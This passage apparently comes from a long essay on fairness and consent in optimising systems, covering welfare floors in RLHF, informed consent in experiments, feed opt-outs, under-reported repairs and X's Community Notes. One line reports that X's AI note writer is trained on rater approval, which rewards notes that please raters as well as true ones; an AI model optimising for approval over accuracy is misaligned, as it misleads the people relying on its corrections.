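The floor removes about 0.13 of the total but spares each member of the minority a loss of 2. Raising the floor to the highest level that everyone can reach gives the maximin policy. MaxMin-RLHF, one of several training methods that Wojtowicz and colleagues cite, applies the maximin idea to training chatbots for people with different types of preference.

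Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor acts like extra weight for the people it protects. Here it raises the minority's weight from 0.2 to about 0.267, where the majority's gain from diversions, 0.8, equals the minority's loss, 3 × 0.267. The increase of 0.067 is also the amount the total falls for each point the floor is raised.

However, an operator could not get the same policy just by adjusting the weights, because the floor is what holds the first dial at the compromise. At a weight of exactly 0.267, every position of that dial scores the same. Slightly below that weight, the best position is 1, and slightly above it, the best position is −1, which gives the minority 4 each and the majority nothing.

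The guarantee covers the average over many decisions, so it suits a system that approves or refuses diversions every week better than one that decides once whether to build a road through the estate.

### RLHF as a random labeller

The impact vector can also be used to work out how ordinary RLHF affects minorities. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the model affects everyone's welfare as if it answered each question by picking a random person from those who labelled the training data and copying that person's choice. This holds if the training questions are distributed like those the model will face in use, and the model answers with the probabilities it has learned. The two are equivalent because the best-fitting model matches the labellers' average choices along every feature, and the impact vector depends only on those averages. Further training towards high-scoring answers would make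 the model more decisive, and the equivalence would no longer hold.

In the city's case, 80% of residents want the diversions. If the labellers mirror the population and choose without error, the model approves 80% of the diversions, which puts the dial at 0.6. Each member of the minority then loses 0.8, less than they would if the total were maximised. If only 5% of the labellers came from the estate, however, the dial would be at 0.9 and each member of the minority would lose 1.7. An operator may therefore set a group's weight without noticing when it recruits labellers.

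A random labeller also ignores how much is at stake. If diversions harmed each minority resident by 10 instead of 3, refusing them all would give the highest total, with an average gain of 2.2. The random labeller would still approve 80% of them, for an average gain of 0.28. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case such a rule loses almost all the achievable welfare.

In return, nobody can gain by lying to it, which makes the rule *strategyproof*. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rule is strategyproof if it settles each question separately, counts only which side each person takes, and never makes a side less likely to win because someone voted for it. Following a random person is one such rule. Exaggeration has no effect, because a passionate yes counts the same as a mild one. False comparisons helped one option win in the earlier Borda count example because all the comparisons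 were combined to choose a single winner, so a lie about one pair could affect another.

RLHF is strategyproof only if people choose without error. When labellers are inconsistent, the training data partly reflect how strong their preferences are, so a labeller can gain influence by acting more certain than she is, and she gains more influence the more she exaggerates.

### Results on real preferences

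Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these rules on four datasets of real choices. They give the most detail on Community Alignment, in which people from five countries compared chatbots' answers. They used 15 features of the answers to estimate separate preferences for each of 2,387 annotators.

Maximizing total welfare, RLHF and the random-person rule each left some annotators worse off than choosing between answers at random would have. When a floor was set on each annotator's welfare, nobody fell below it. Average welfare declined as the floor rose, and most of the decline was due to the few annotators who would otherwise have fallen below the floor.

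Following a random person produced a total 26% below the best achievable in this dataset. The loss was 15.7% for choices about who should receive a kidney, where people mostly agreed on what mattered but not on how much. It was 41.8% for moral dilemmas that divided people more evenly. Resistance to lying therefore sacrifices less of the total where people broadly agree, but a population with little conflict also has less need for a fair way to resolve it.

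The floors protect people's *estimated* welfare. The average annotator made only 57 comparisons, and a linear model of each person's preferences predicted about three quarters of the choices held out for testing. The researchers also split each person's answers into two halves and used each half to estimate how much every annotator's participation helped or harmed every other. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. The general pattern may be reliable, but an operator could easily be wrong about which individuals need a floor.

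### Can a few people hold everyone back?

A floor for every individual nearly gives each one a veto. If one resident would lose 30 points from the diversions instead of 3, a floor of 0 for her holds the first dial at 1/30 and cuts the majority's gain from 2 to about 1.03, however small her weight in the total. Floors can also reward exaggeration. If the members of the minority claimed to lose 30 each when they actually lost 3, they would each gain 0.9 instead of 0.

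Sometimes people want a veto. Few would accept a false accusation of fraud so that others could get slightly faster service. For milder harms, the operator can set a lower floor. With a floor of −1, the city's total falls only from 1.2 to 1.13. The operator can also protect groups instead of individuals, which gives less power to a single unusual person. Basing the floor on measured harm, such as noise or waiting times, leaves less room for exaggeration than asking people how much they mind.

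Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a "public spirit" rule, under which people accept a personal loss if the gain to society is large enough. If residents of the estate would accept a loss no greater than the population's average gain, the first dial could rise to 0.71. Each member of the minority would then lose 1.14, equal to the average gain. The operator would have to find out whether the residents have that much public spirit, and the majority would benefit from assuming that they do.

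Scarcity also limits how high a floor can be. In the ARMMAN trial with 300 calls a week for 3,000 mothers, guaranteeing every mother a call once in twenty weeks would use half the calls. Guaranteeing one every ten weeks would use all of them and leave none for the system to allocate. A low floor could still help mothers who would otherwise never rank high enough to get a call.

### Groups that nobody has named

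To protect a group directly, an operator must first define it and record who belongs to it. Some people have good reason to object to a welfare office keeping a list of migrants, and an official list of groups will leave some groups out. But not collecting this information can also hide harm. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias only because the hospital recorded patients' race. The software never used race, which shows that an organisation can keep such records to check a system without feeding them into it.

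Robust training and individual floors don't need group labels. However, robust training may protect the wrong people, and individual floors require a lot of information about each person. Annotators supply that information by comparing answers, but most mothers and welfare applicants never give a system anything similar.

An operator can miss harm to people who belong to two groups at once, even when it measures both groups. Suppose a welfare check wrongly flags 30% of migrant women and Dutch men, but only 10% of migrant men and Dutch women. If the four groups are equally large, the error rate is 20% for women, men, migrants and Dutch nationals. Audits by sex and by nationality would both show equal error rates, even though the check wrongly flags migrant women three times as often as migrant men. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine people with more than one racial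 or ethnic identity in their comparison of Black and White patients.

Researchers have developed methods that check many combinations of characteristics at once, but these methods depend on the characteristics that the operator has recorded. Robust training goes further, because its guarantee covers every group above the chosen size, including combinations that nobody thought to check. Very small groups are still hard to protect. Lowering the protected share from 20% to 1% raises the limit on reweighting from 16 to 9,801, which lets training concentrate on a few extreme cases. A group that small may also provide too little data to tell whether the protection worked.

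## Can a population consent to being optimised?

A welfare floor limits how much a system may harm someone, but the operator sets the floor and may never ask that person whether she accepts it. In medicine, doctors and researchers normally get permission through *informed consent*. They explain what will happen, and the person decides whether to take part. Her decision counts only if she has enough information, has thought about it and decides freely. An operator that serves a whole population can rarely meet these conditions.

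A city can't apply a traffic plan only to the residents who agree to it, and if it needed everyone's agreement, hardly any plan would go ahead. If each resident independently had a 99% chance of agreeing to a plan, all 100 residents of a small district would agree to about 37% of plans, but all 1,000 residents of a larger one would agree to only about one in 23,000.

People may also not be free to refuse if refusing means losing something they need. A welfare applicant who objects to a computer ranking her file may have no other way to get the money. A mother who withholds her details from a health programme may stop receiving its messages.

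One person's consent also affects other people. ARMMAN's system ranks a new mother partly by how similar women responded in the past, so their records can affect whether she gets a call. Refusals matter too, because people who refuse often differ from people who agree. *Optimizing pharmacologic treatment for neonatal opioid withdrawal syndrome (OPTimize NOW)*, a trial with newborns, sought a waiver of consent because of concern that asking for consent would tilt its sample towards stable families with less severe opioid dependency. A health programme that learned only from women who had signed a form could likewise learn least about those in the most difficult circumstances.

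### When medical researchers may go ahead without asking

Medical researchers meet the same problem in *cluster randomised trials*, which assign whole groups, such as hospital wards or towns, to different treatments. This lets researchers measure effects that spread within a group. An anti-smoking campaign in a town, for example, reaches everyone there, including visitors. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) was the first international ethics guidance for these trials.

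Under the statement, researchers must normally get each participant's consent before they intervene or collect her data, though they may ask after random assignment if necessary. An ethics committee may waive consent only if the study would both be infeasible without the waiver and pose no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life, including those of a routine medical examination. Researchers may not randomise groups just to avoid asking for consent. A waiver for one part of a study doesn't cover the rest. For example, researchers may get a waiver for a health campaign that residents can't avoid, but they still need residents' consent to interview them about it. Researchers can show respect by informing people through leaflets and posters, but this does not count as consent.

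By this standard, a city could probably compare two ways of prioritising pothole repairs without asking every driver. It would have a much weaker case for testing a new way of choosing which families to investigate for fraud, because a false accusation can do serious harm.

Researchers don't always justify their waivers this carefully. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* quotes a team that tested an automated alert in patients' electronic records. The team explained that the alert added to normal care, required no response and was unlikely to do harm. These reasons all concern risk and don't show that asking for consent was infeasible. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) reviewed trials in which groups switch to a new treatment one after another. Among those that reported on patients' consent, almost half had not obtained it or had waived it, many without a clear reason.

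One of the statement's exemptions would transfer badly to city services. If a trial gives doctors new training, their patients don't automatically count as participants, since a doctor must still act in each patient's interest. A welfare investigator who receives a new ranking tool has no such duty to applicants, so the same exemption would leave them unprotected. *Ethical issues in cluster randomized trials conducted in low- and middle-income countries* notes that the statement's drafters acknowledged that these countries were underrepresented among them, which matters for programmes like ARMMAN's. Goldstein and colleagues (2025) identified 24 gaps in the statement, and a revised version was still forthcoming in January 2026.

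More fundamentally, the statement covers only research, which Weijer and colleagues define as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. A project meant only to improve a local service generally falls outside this definition and may need no ethics review. An operator can therefore change its ranking for all users without asking an ethics committee, while a university team has to apply to one to test the same change on half of them.

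### Facebook's experiment on emotions

A famous dispute over this difference arose from an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who don't interact directly. For one group, Facebook hid some of their friends' posts that contained a positive word, and for another group it hid some that contained a negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the person loaded the feed. Each group had its own control group, from which Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in the participants' own posts. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with the control groups.

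| Posts that Facebook hid | Share of positive words | Share of negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Some negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest change amounts to one fewer positive word every five weeks. No effect was larger than 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues point out that even their smallest effect would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. But word counts don't measure how people felt, and someone may write less cheerfully to match the tone of her feed without being sadder. A tiny average could also hide a larger effect on a few vulnerable people, and the paper mentions no requirement for selection except using Facebook in English.

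The researchers treated each user's acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy when opening an account as informed consent. That would fall well short of the Ottawa Statement's standard, since a general policy doesn't tell people about a particular study's purpose, methods and risks. Nobody asked the friends whose posts Facebook hid, although they lost readers. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected that the study had no consent beyond the terms of service and no meaningful outside review.

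Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern* that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out. But as a private company, Facebook didn't have to follow the American rules for research on human subjects. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its review programme didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

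The best-known defence is that companies make untested changes all the time and hardly anybody objects. Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, gives the example of an employer who wonders whether staff would save more for retirement if they knew what colleagues their own age were saving. The employer may send everyone a letter with this information, or everyone a letter without it. Meyer argues that the employer may therefore also send each letter to half the staff to find out which one helps. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to object only to the test.

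Researchers disagree about how often people object to experiments on policies they would otherwise accept. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes studies in which many people who read about an A/B test complained that nobody had asked for consent. Fewer than 1% made that complaint when a leader imposed an untested policy on everyone. But Mislavsky and colleagues found in *Critical Condition* that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst policy. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, attributed the opposite result to a statistical error. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then ran five preregistered studies to settle the matter, and found that people do often disapprove of experiments while approving of the policies they compare.

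Even if the illusion is common, Meyer's argument shows only that a low-risk experiment can be as acceptable as an untested change, not that the change itself is acceptable. Someone who objects to the Facebook study could accept the comparison and conclude that a platform's ordinary ranking changes need more justification too.

Meyer also limits the argument to low-risk tests of how a service affects its own users, where asking for consent would spoil the results and the people tested are among those who could benefit. She supports independent review beforehand and telling participants afterwards, and thinks the Facebook study should have included both. If a test reveals something important and the operator changes nothing, it may have a duty to publish the result so that users can decide whether to stay. An operator could meet all these conditions without getting anyone's individual consent.

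### Opting out of a profiled feed

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users refuse part of what a platform does without leaving it. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer a version of each recommender system that works without *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. Article 27(3) requires the switch between versions to be directly and easily accessible.

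In 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands because Facebook and Instagram returned users who had chosen another feed to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved between sections. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts that an Amsterdam court found that making people choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue", and ordered Meta to remember their choice. Meta changed the apps in January 2026, although about 4% of users still had the old version in mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order that month and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million.

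Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that the company now appeared to comply. The group found compliance hard to check, partly because Meta was testing different versions of the interface on different users.

EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, has filed a similar complaint against YouTube, whose option it calls counter-intuitive and difficult to access. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) advises platforms in its guidelines to present the options equally and to stop profiling people while they use the other feed.

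There is no public figure for how many people switch. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research that would include this question. Evidence about other optional controls suggests that the number could be low. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports from documents in American lawsuits that often fewer than 2% of minors used safety tools such as reminders to take a break. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional one. But reminders are meant to get people to use an app less, whereas many of the Americans in YouGov's poll said they wanted a chronological feed.

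If 98% of users leave a setting alone, they haven't necessarily agreed to it. Some may like the profiled feed, while others don't know they have a choice or have given up looking for it. Companies' interests can also affect how well a control works. Chapman and Steinberg report that TikTok's leaders at first required new screen-time tools to reduce use of the app by no more than 5%.

When a platform offers an easy, well-publicised opt-out, a reader who doesn't use it can be giving some permission for her clicks to rank her own feed, but she can't consent for other people, such as a shopkeeper who loses customers when a false rumour spreads.

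A reader who opts out is also still affected by what others see. TikTok's non-profiled feed shows videos that are popular nearby and around the world, according to Social Media Today, so it still depends on what people with profiled feeds watch. A feed of only friends' posts includes whatever those friends pick up from their own feeds and pass on.

Her choice also affects her friends. In another Social Media Today article, the head of Instagram says that people who see only accounts they follow use the app less and send fewer likes and messages, so their friends use it less too. Instagram has a commercial reason to stress this, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means even a refusal isn't a purely private decision.

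### Asking someone who speaks for the group

If asking everyone is impractical, an operator might ask someone in charge. Suppose the operator of Kilkari, the Indian government's health message service, wants to test an AI ranking of health workers' calls in half of a state's districts, and the state's health director must approve the test. The Ottawa Statement calls such a person a *gatekeeper*. The director may give permission on behalf of the health service if the job carries that authority and the people in the group recognise it. That permission can cover matters such as staff time and cost.

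But the director can't consent for the women. Consent on another person's behalf is normally for people who can't decide for themselves, and it should come from someone who knows their values well. These women can decide for themselves, and the director doesn't know their values well. The director's interests may also differ from theirs. If the ministry judges the state by how many women listen, the director may welcome a ranking that passes over those who are hardest to bring back. The director's approval also couldn't justify taking effective care away from the comparison districts, since the statement forbids depriving a control group of care it would have had without the trial.

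Weijer and colleagues also recommend consulting the group when a trial could substantially affect its interests, for example through public meetings, advisory boards or local radio. A city could do this before changing how it ranks repairs. Residents might explain that one broken street light makes people afraid to walk to the bus, which the repair records don't show. Consultation would probably improve the plan, and officials would have to hear objections before acting.

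However, the statement does not make the results of a consultation binding, so the city could hear residents' objections and proceed unchanged. The people who come to a meeting may also be the ones who already file the most repair requests. A citizens' assembly can reduce this second problem by selecting its members by lottery. A consultation can therefore support the claim that the city took residents' interests seriously, but not that they agreed.

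### Authority from a vote

Elected bodies can bind people who said no, which consent can't do. If a city council votes for a system that checks welfare applications, an applicant can't exempt herself by objecting. In return, she can usually help vote the council out. A council can also set limits in advance, such as a maximum rate of false accusations or a ban on using certain data.

This authority is often too general to cover the decisions that matter most. A council may approve "finding incorrect applications" and leave decisions about the training data to its staff. In Amsterdam, adjustments to the data seem to have moved the errors from migrants to Dutch nationals and women, and a general vote for a fraud check would not have settled whether that was acceptable. Voters also judge a council on many issues at once, and welfare applicants are a small share of voters. Some applicants may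 not be entitled to vote at all.

Public health officials have long had to justify measures that people can't refuse, such as quarantine. In 2002 the ethicist James Childress and colleagues proposed five tests for such measures. A measure should be *effective*, and it should be *necessary*, meaning that officials could not reach the goal without overriding people's choices or other moral claims. Its benefits should outweigh those infringements (*proportionality*), and it should be the mildest version that would still work (*least infringement*). Officials should also justify it in public.

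Amsterdam's system had trouble with effectiveness before the other tests were applied. Even a more accurate system might be unnecessary if a clearer application form would prevent most mistakes. If some checks were still needed, the least infringing option might be to ask for a missing document before opening an investigation.

Proportionality is harder to judge. Suppose 1,000 investigations find 100 incorrect applications. The other 900 applicants were investigated needlessly, and the test doesn't specify how many would be too many. It requires officials to state the trade-off, but they still have to decide how much one person's burden counts against another's benefit.

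### What people would have accepted

An operator that has asked nobody sometimes argues that people *would* accept its policy if they were informed and reasonable. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A mother who never agreed to a ranking hasn't given up any right to complain about it. Hypothetical consent can still help test whether the reasons for a policy are good enough to give to the people it harms.

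ARMMAN could apply the test by imagining a woman who doesn't know whether she will be Asha, who is hard to bring back to the programme, or Bina, who responds readily to a call. She would surely reject a rule that skipped mothers because of their religion, and probably one that nobody was willing to explain to her. It is less clear whether she would want calls to go to the women who respond best, because a cautious woman might accept less listening in total in case she turned out to be Asha.

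The answer therefore depends on how cautious the operator imagines her to be. Harsanyi thought she would maximise average welfare, while the philosopher John Rawls thought she would give priority to the worst-off. An operator can easily imagine a person who prefers what it already planned to do.

ARMMAN could check whether the mothers would have accepted the ranking by asking some of them. If it explained the ranking and the reasons for it, and many of the women still thought it unfair, it would be hard to argue that they would have accepted it.

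## How can a population tell the system it is wrong?

If ARMMAN asked a sample of mothers about its ranking, it would hear objections only when it chose to ask. People also object unprompted, by reporting broken street lights, appealing against decisions and writing corrections to misleading posts. Each of these channels measures objections with its own errors. Some people use it far more than others, it carries only certain kinds of message, it takes time, and an organised group may be able to distort the results.

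### The streets nobody reports

New York's 311 service receives more than three million reports a year about problems such as fallen trees and potholes. A district that sends few reports may have little damage, or its residents may seldom call. The city can't tell which from the number of reports, because it doesn't know about damage that nobody reports.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate the two explanations by using duplicate reports. The first report of a damaged tree establishes that the damage exists. Any further reports before an inspector arrives then show how readily people in that area report a problem that is certainly there. The estimated reporting rate is

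λ = number of further reports / total time between first reports and inspections

If people report each damaged tree independently and at a steady rate of λ reports a day, the average delay between the damage and the first report is 1/λ days. Suppose that in two invented districts, Northside and Southside, inspectors reach each of ten damaged trees ten days after its first report, which gives 100 days of waiting in each district. Northside's residents send 20 further reports in that time, so λ is 0.2 and the average delay is five days. Southside's residents send five, so λ is 0.05 and the average delay is 20 days.

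Now a storm damages 100 trees in each district. The chance that somebody reports a particular tree within t days is 1 − e^(−λt).

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged trees | 100 | 100 |
| Trees reported within ten days | 86 | 39 |
| Repairs, if the city divides 60 in proportion to reported trees | 41 | 19 |

The damage is equal, but Northside gets more than twice as many repairs. A model that learned to predict reports would have the same bias, however accurate it was. The hospital software that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs had a similar bias.

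Liu and colleagues applied their method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees made between 2017 and 2020. For a hazardous tree of average size in poor condition, they estimated an average reporting delay of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For less visible damage to roots, sewers or pavements, the delays were 111 and 221 days. For trees in similar condition, reporting rates were higher in areas that were more densely populated, richer and whiter, and had more college graduates. They also found large differences between neighbourhoods in Chicago.

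The city's response added to the gap. For the most dangerous problems, the median time from damage to repair was no more than two days in Manhattan and about 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported such problems quickly but repairs were slow, so encouraging more calls there would not address the main cause of the delay.

New York's parks department was considering several remedies. It could rank jobs by when the damage probably happened instead of when the first report arrived. A Southside tree reported today has probably been broken for about 20 days, so it would go ahead of a similar Northside tree reported 10 days ago, which has probably been broken for 15. The department could also send more crews to areas that report slowly, or inspect them without waiting for a call.

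The method works for problems that many strangers can see, and it requires the city to record duplicate reports. It doesn't suit bed bugs in a flat, because the few people who know about them are likely to talk to each other. The parks department gives priority to problems with more reports, which can also distort reporting, since twenty neighbours can move a tree up the list by all calling about it. Liu and colleagues removed repeat reports by the same person from their data, but that doesn't remove reports from a campaign by many people.

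A reporting line also handles only the messages its designers expected. In *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes calling 311 with a question about a New York identity card and learning that the service had no category for it. The operator couldn't open a case and could only forward the question as feedback, with a reply due in 14 business days. A resident who thinks the city ranks repairs by the wrong standard might have the same difficulty reporting it.

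### Why a successful appeal leaves the rule in place

An appeal can include much more detail than a repair request and can force the operator to act, but normally only on one decision. Suppose a welfare model treats frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud and wrongly flags 100 families a month. Ten appeal and win. The other 90 still face an investigation, and the next month the model flags another 100 families because nobody has changed how it treats addresses.

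For appeals to correct the rule, the agency has to record why each decision was wrong and look for recurring causes. It could promise to review the model whenever, say, five successful appeals in a month have the same cause. Without such a promise, officials can keep clearing families on appeal while the people who maintain the model never learn that anything is wrong.

Appeals are also a biased sample of errors. People are more likely to appeal if they have time, speak the language well and know someone who can advise them. If the agency retrained its model on the corrected files, the model might learn that changes of address are innocent among people who resemble the successful appellants, and keep flagging everyone else. A fall in appeals could mean that the model has improved or that people have given up. The agency can find out which by checking a random sample of uncontested decisions.

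In ARMMAN's tests of group-level directives, a correction did change the ranking for everybody, but only a manager could give one.

### Corrections that need support from both sides

X's Community Notes lets ordinary users respond collectively to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which is a stricter form of the bridging used in some feed experiments. If a majority of ratings were enough, the larger or better organised side could publish whatever notes it liked.

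X infers who usually disagrees from the ratings themselves. It uses *matrix factorisation*, which summarises a huge table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note. The model predicts each rating as

rating = average level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software searches for the numbers that best fit all the ratings. In the basic version of the rule, X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.4, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

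Suppose the average level and leniency add up to 0.4 for every rater, and that ninety raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 90 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Average rating from the 10 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Average rating from everyone | **0.92** | 0.85 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.2 | **0.45** |

Note A is more popular, but much of its support comes from raters who share its viewpoint. After the model adjusts for that, A's helpfulness score is only 0.2, so X shows B instead. The real software also penalises large scores, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoints (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). The model therefore explains as much of the support as it can by viewpoints and attributes only the rest to helpfulness. The penalty also keeps scores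 low for notes with few ratings.

Each viewpoint is a single number, which roughly corresponds to a position between left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream news. Two raters with the same politics may differ greatly in how much they trust such institutions. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, they have agreed across that divide, but a model with only one axis can't represent the divide.

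Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also barely divided raters over trust, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most over trust. This gap doesn't prove that X was wrong to hold the notes back, since some may have been less helpful, and notes that divide people over trust haven't bridged that division. But a designer has to decide which disagreements a note must bridge, and X's model accounts for only one.

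### What Community Notes catches and what it misses

A 2024 study judged 97% of the notes that appeared about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, as X's engineers report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). But vaccines have plenty of authoritative sources, so the figure may not apply to notes on a rumour about yesterday's vote count. The system measures agreement among raters as a proxy for accuracy.

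Speed matters because most people see a post soon after it appears. Earlier research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues found that reposts fell by about 50% when a note appeared within 12 hours, but by less than 10% when it took about 48 hours. In R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, the median time to a verdict was about six hours for notes that received one. That is fast enough to help, but most notes never receive a verdict.

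Coverage is the greatest weakness. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of all notes were still waiting for enough ratings in October 2026. The watchdog NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false claims it examined on X about that autumn's American midterm elections had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in Los Angeles's mayoral election. Fact-checkers, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed it, and both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none won enough support across viewpoints to appear. Bridging is therefore least likely to produce a correction when a false claim has become a mark of political loyalty.

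In data from 2022 to 2024, Chuai and colleagues found that X had displayed only 10% of proposed notes and that 30.2% of those later disappeared. Once a note was visible, it received many ratings. People who usually agreed with its writer tended to support it, while people who usually disagreed rated it down. Notes about health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential accounts.

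Requiring agreement makes it hard for one side to force a note through but easier to block one. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified five accounts that worked together during Britain's 2024 election to protect posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates. They rated down 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they targeted, and an unusually large share of the visible notes on 84 posts disappeared. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and other raters may have caused some of the removals. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that hostile raters making up 5–20% of the total could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

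X's defence against unreliable raters can create a different distortion. In September 2022 it began to reward people whose ratings matched the eventual verdict, and made new contributors earn the right to write notes this way. This gives a rater who expects to be outvoted a reason to hide her opinion. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change, and that controversial posts received relatively fewer notes. Long-standing raters moved more than newcomers did, as one would expect if the reward had changed their behaviour, though some raters may simply have become less partisan. The researchers propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent, whether or not they agree with the majority.

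Small language communities have a simpler problem, a shortage of raters. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. A better formula would do little for these users, who mainly need more raters.

### When the operator writes the corrections

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, but people still decide which ones appear by rating them. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86% a year later. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a human.

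In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes on X posts with 1,332 human notes, using ratings from 42,521 people. Raters on the left, centre and right all rated the AI notes higher on average, though the advantage shrank towards the political extremes. But X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

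R Street Institute found the opposite order across all AI writers, with X displaying 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Unlike Li and Bakker, the institute did not compare notes on the same posts. The gap also held for political notes, at 15.8% for AI and 5.7% for humans. Both kinds of note took about the same time to get a verdict.

X has also tried "collaborative notes", which an AI system drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the revisions generally made notes more helpful. The system often adopted factual corrections but rarely people's judgements about whether a post needed a note. Collaborative notes reached the public less often than other notes, largely because too few people rated them, but they tended to cover posts that had attracted no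 other notes.

More writers can't remove the shortage of raters, so X's main AI writer, the Community Writer, predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note and skips most of the others. It kept only 17% of the posts in its largest stream of candidates. This saves volunteers' time, but it may also steer the writer away from divisive claims, which raters are unlikely to agree on. X has also trained one of the writer's models on what raters previously found helpful, and this training encourages notes that please raters as well as notes that are true.

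In September 2026, six accounts that use the Community Writer wrote 55% of all the notes that raters found helpful, and DiResta reports that X runs all six. Raters can still reject any note, and X publishes the data and the code, so outsiders can look for bias. But X set up Community Notes so that users would decide what needed correcting, and the company now writes most of the corrections they see. If X's writer missed some kind of falsehood, rating alone could not make up for it, because raters can only rate notes that someone has proposed.

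### Asking people to deliberate

A note can correct a post but not the formula that put it at the top of the feed. To question the formula, people need a way to discuss what the system should do. Konya and colleagues define a person's will as the judgement she reaches after deliberation. Several methods try to collect such judgements from large groups.

Polis is an online tool that shows participants short statements written by others. They can agree, disagree or pass on each statement and add their own, but they can't reply, which removes the reward for insults. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that win support in every group. One way to score a statement is to multiply the shares of each group that agree with it. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group agree with a statement, it has 76%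 support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 65% support in each group scores 0.42 and ranks higher.

Taiwan used Polis when ride-sharing services such as Uber divided the public. Tang reports that the statements with broad support were taken into discussions with the interested parties and then into the slower work of regulation. The results therefore informed rules for an industry, though officials still had to write them.

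**Collective Constitutional AI** applied Polis to a chatbot. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas matched Anthropic's own constitution. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

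That model was an experiment, but the project had a small effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle from the public's list, about respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The company chose which principle to adopt and was not obliged to adopt any.

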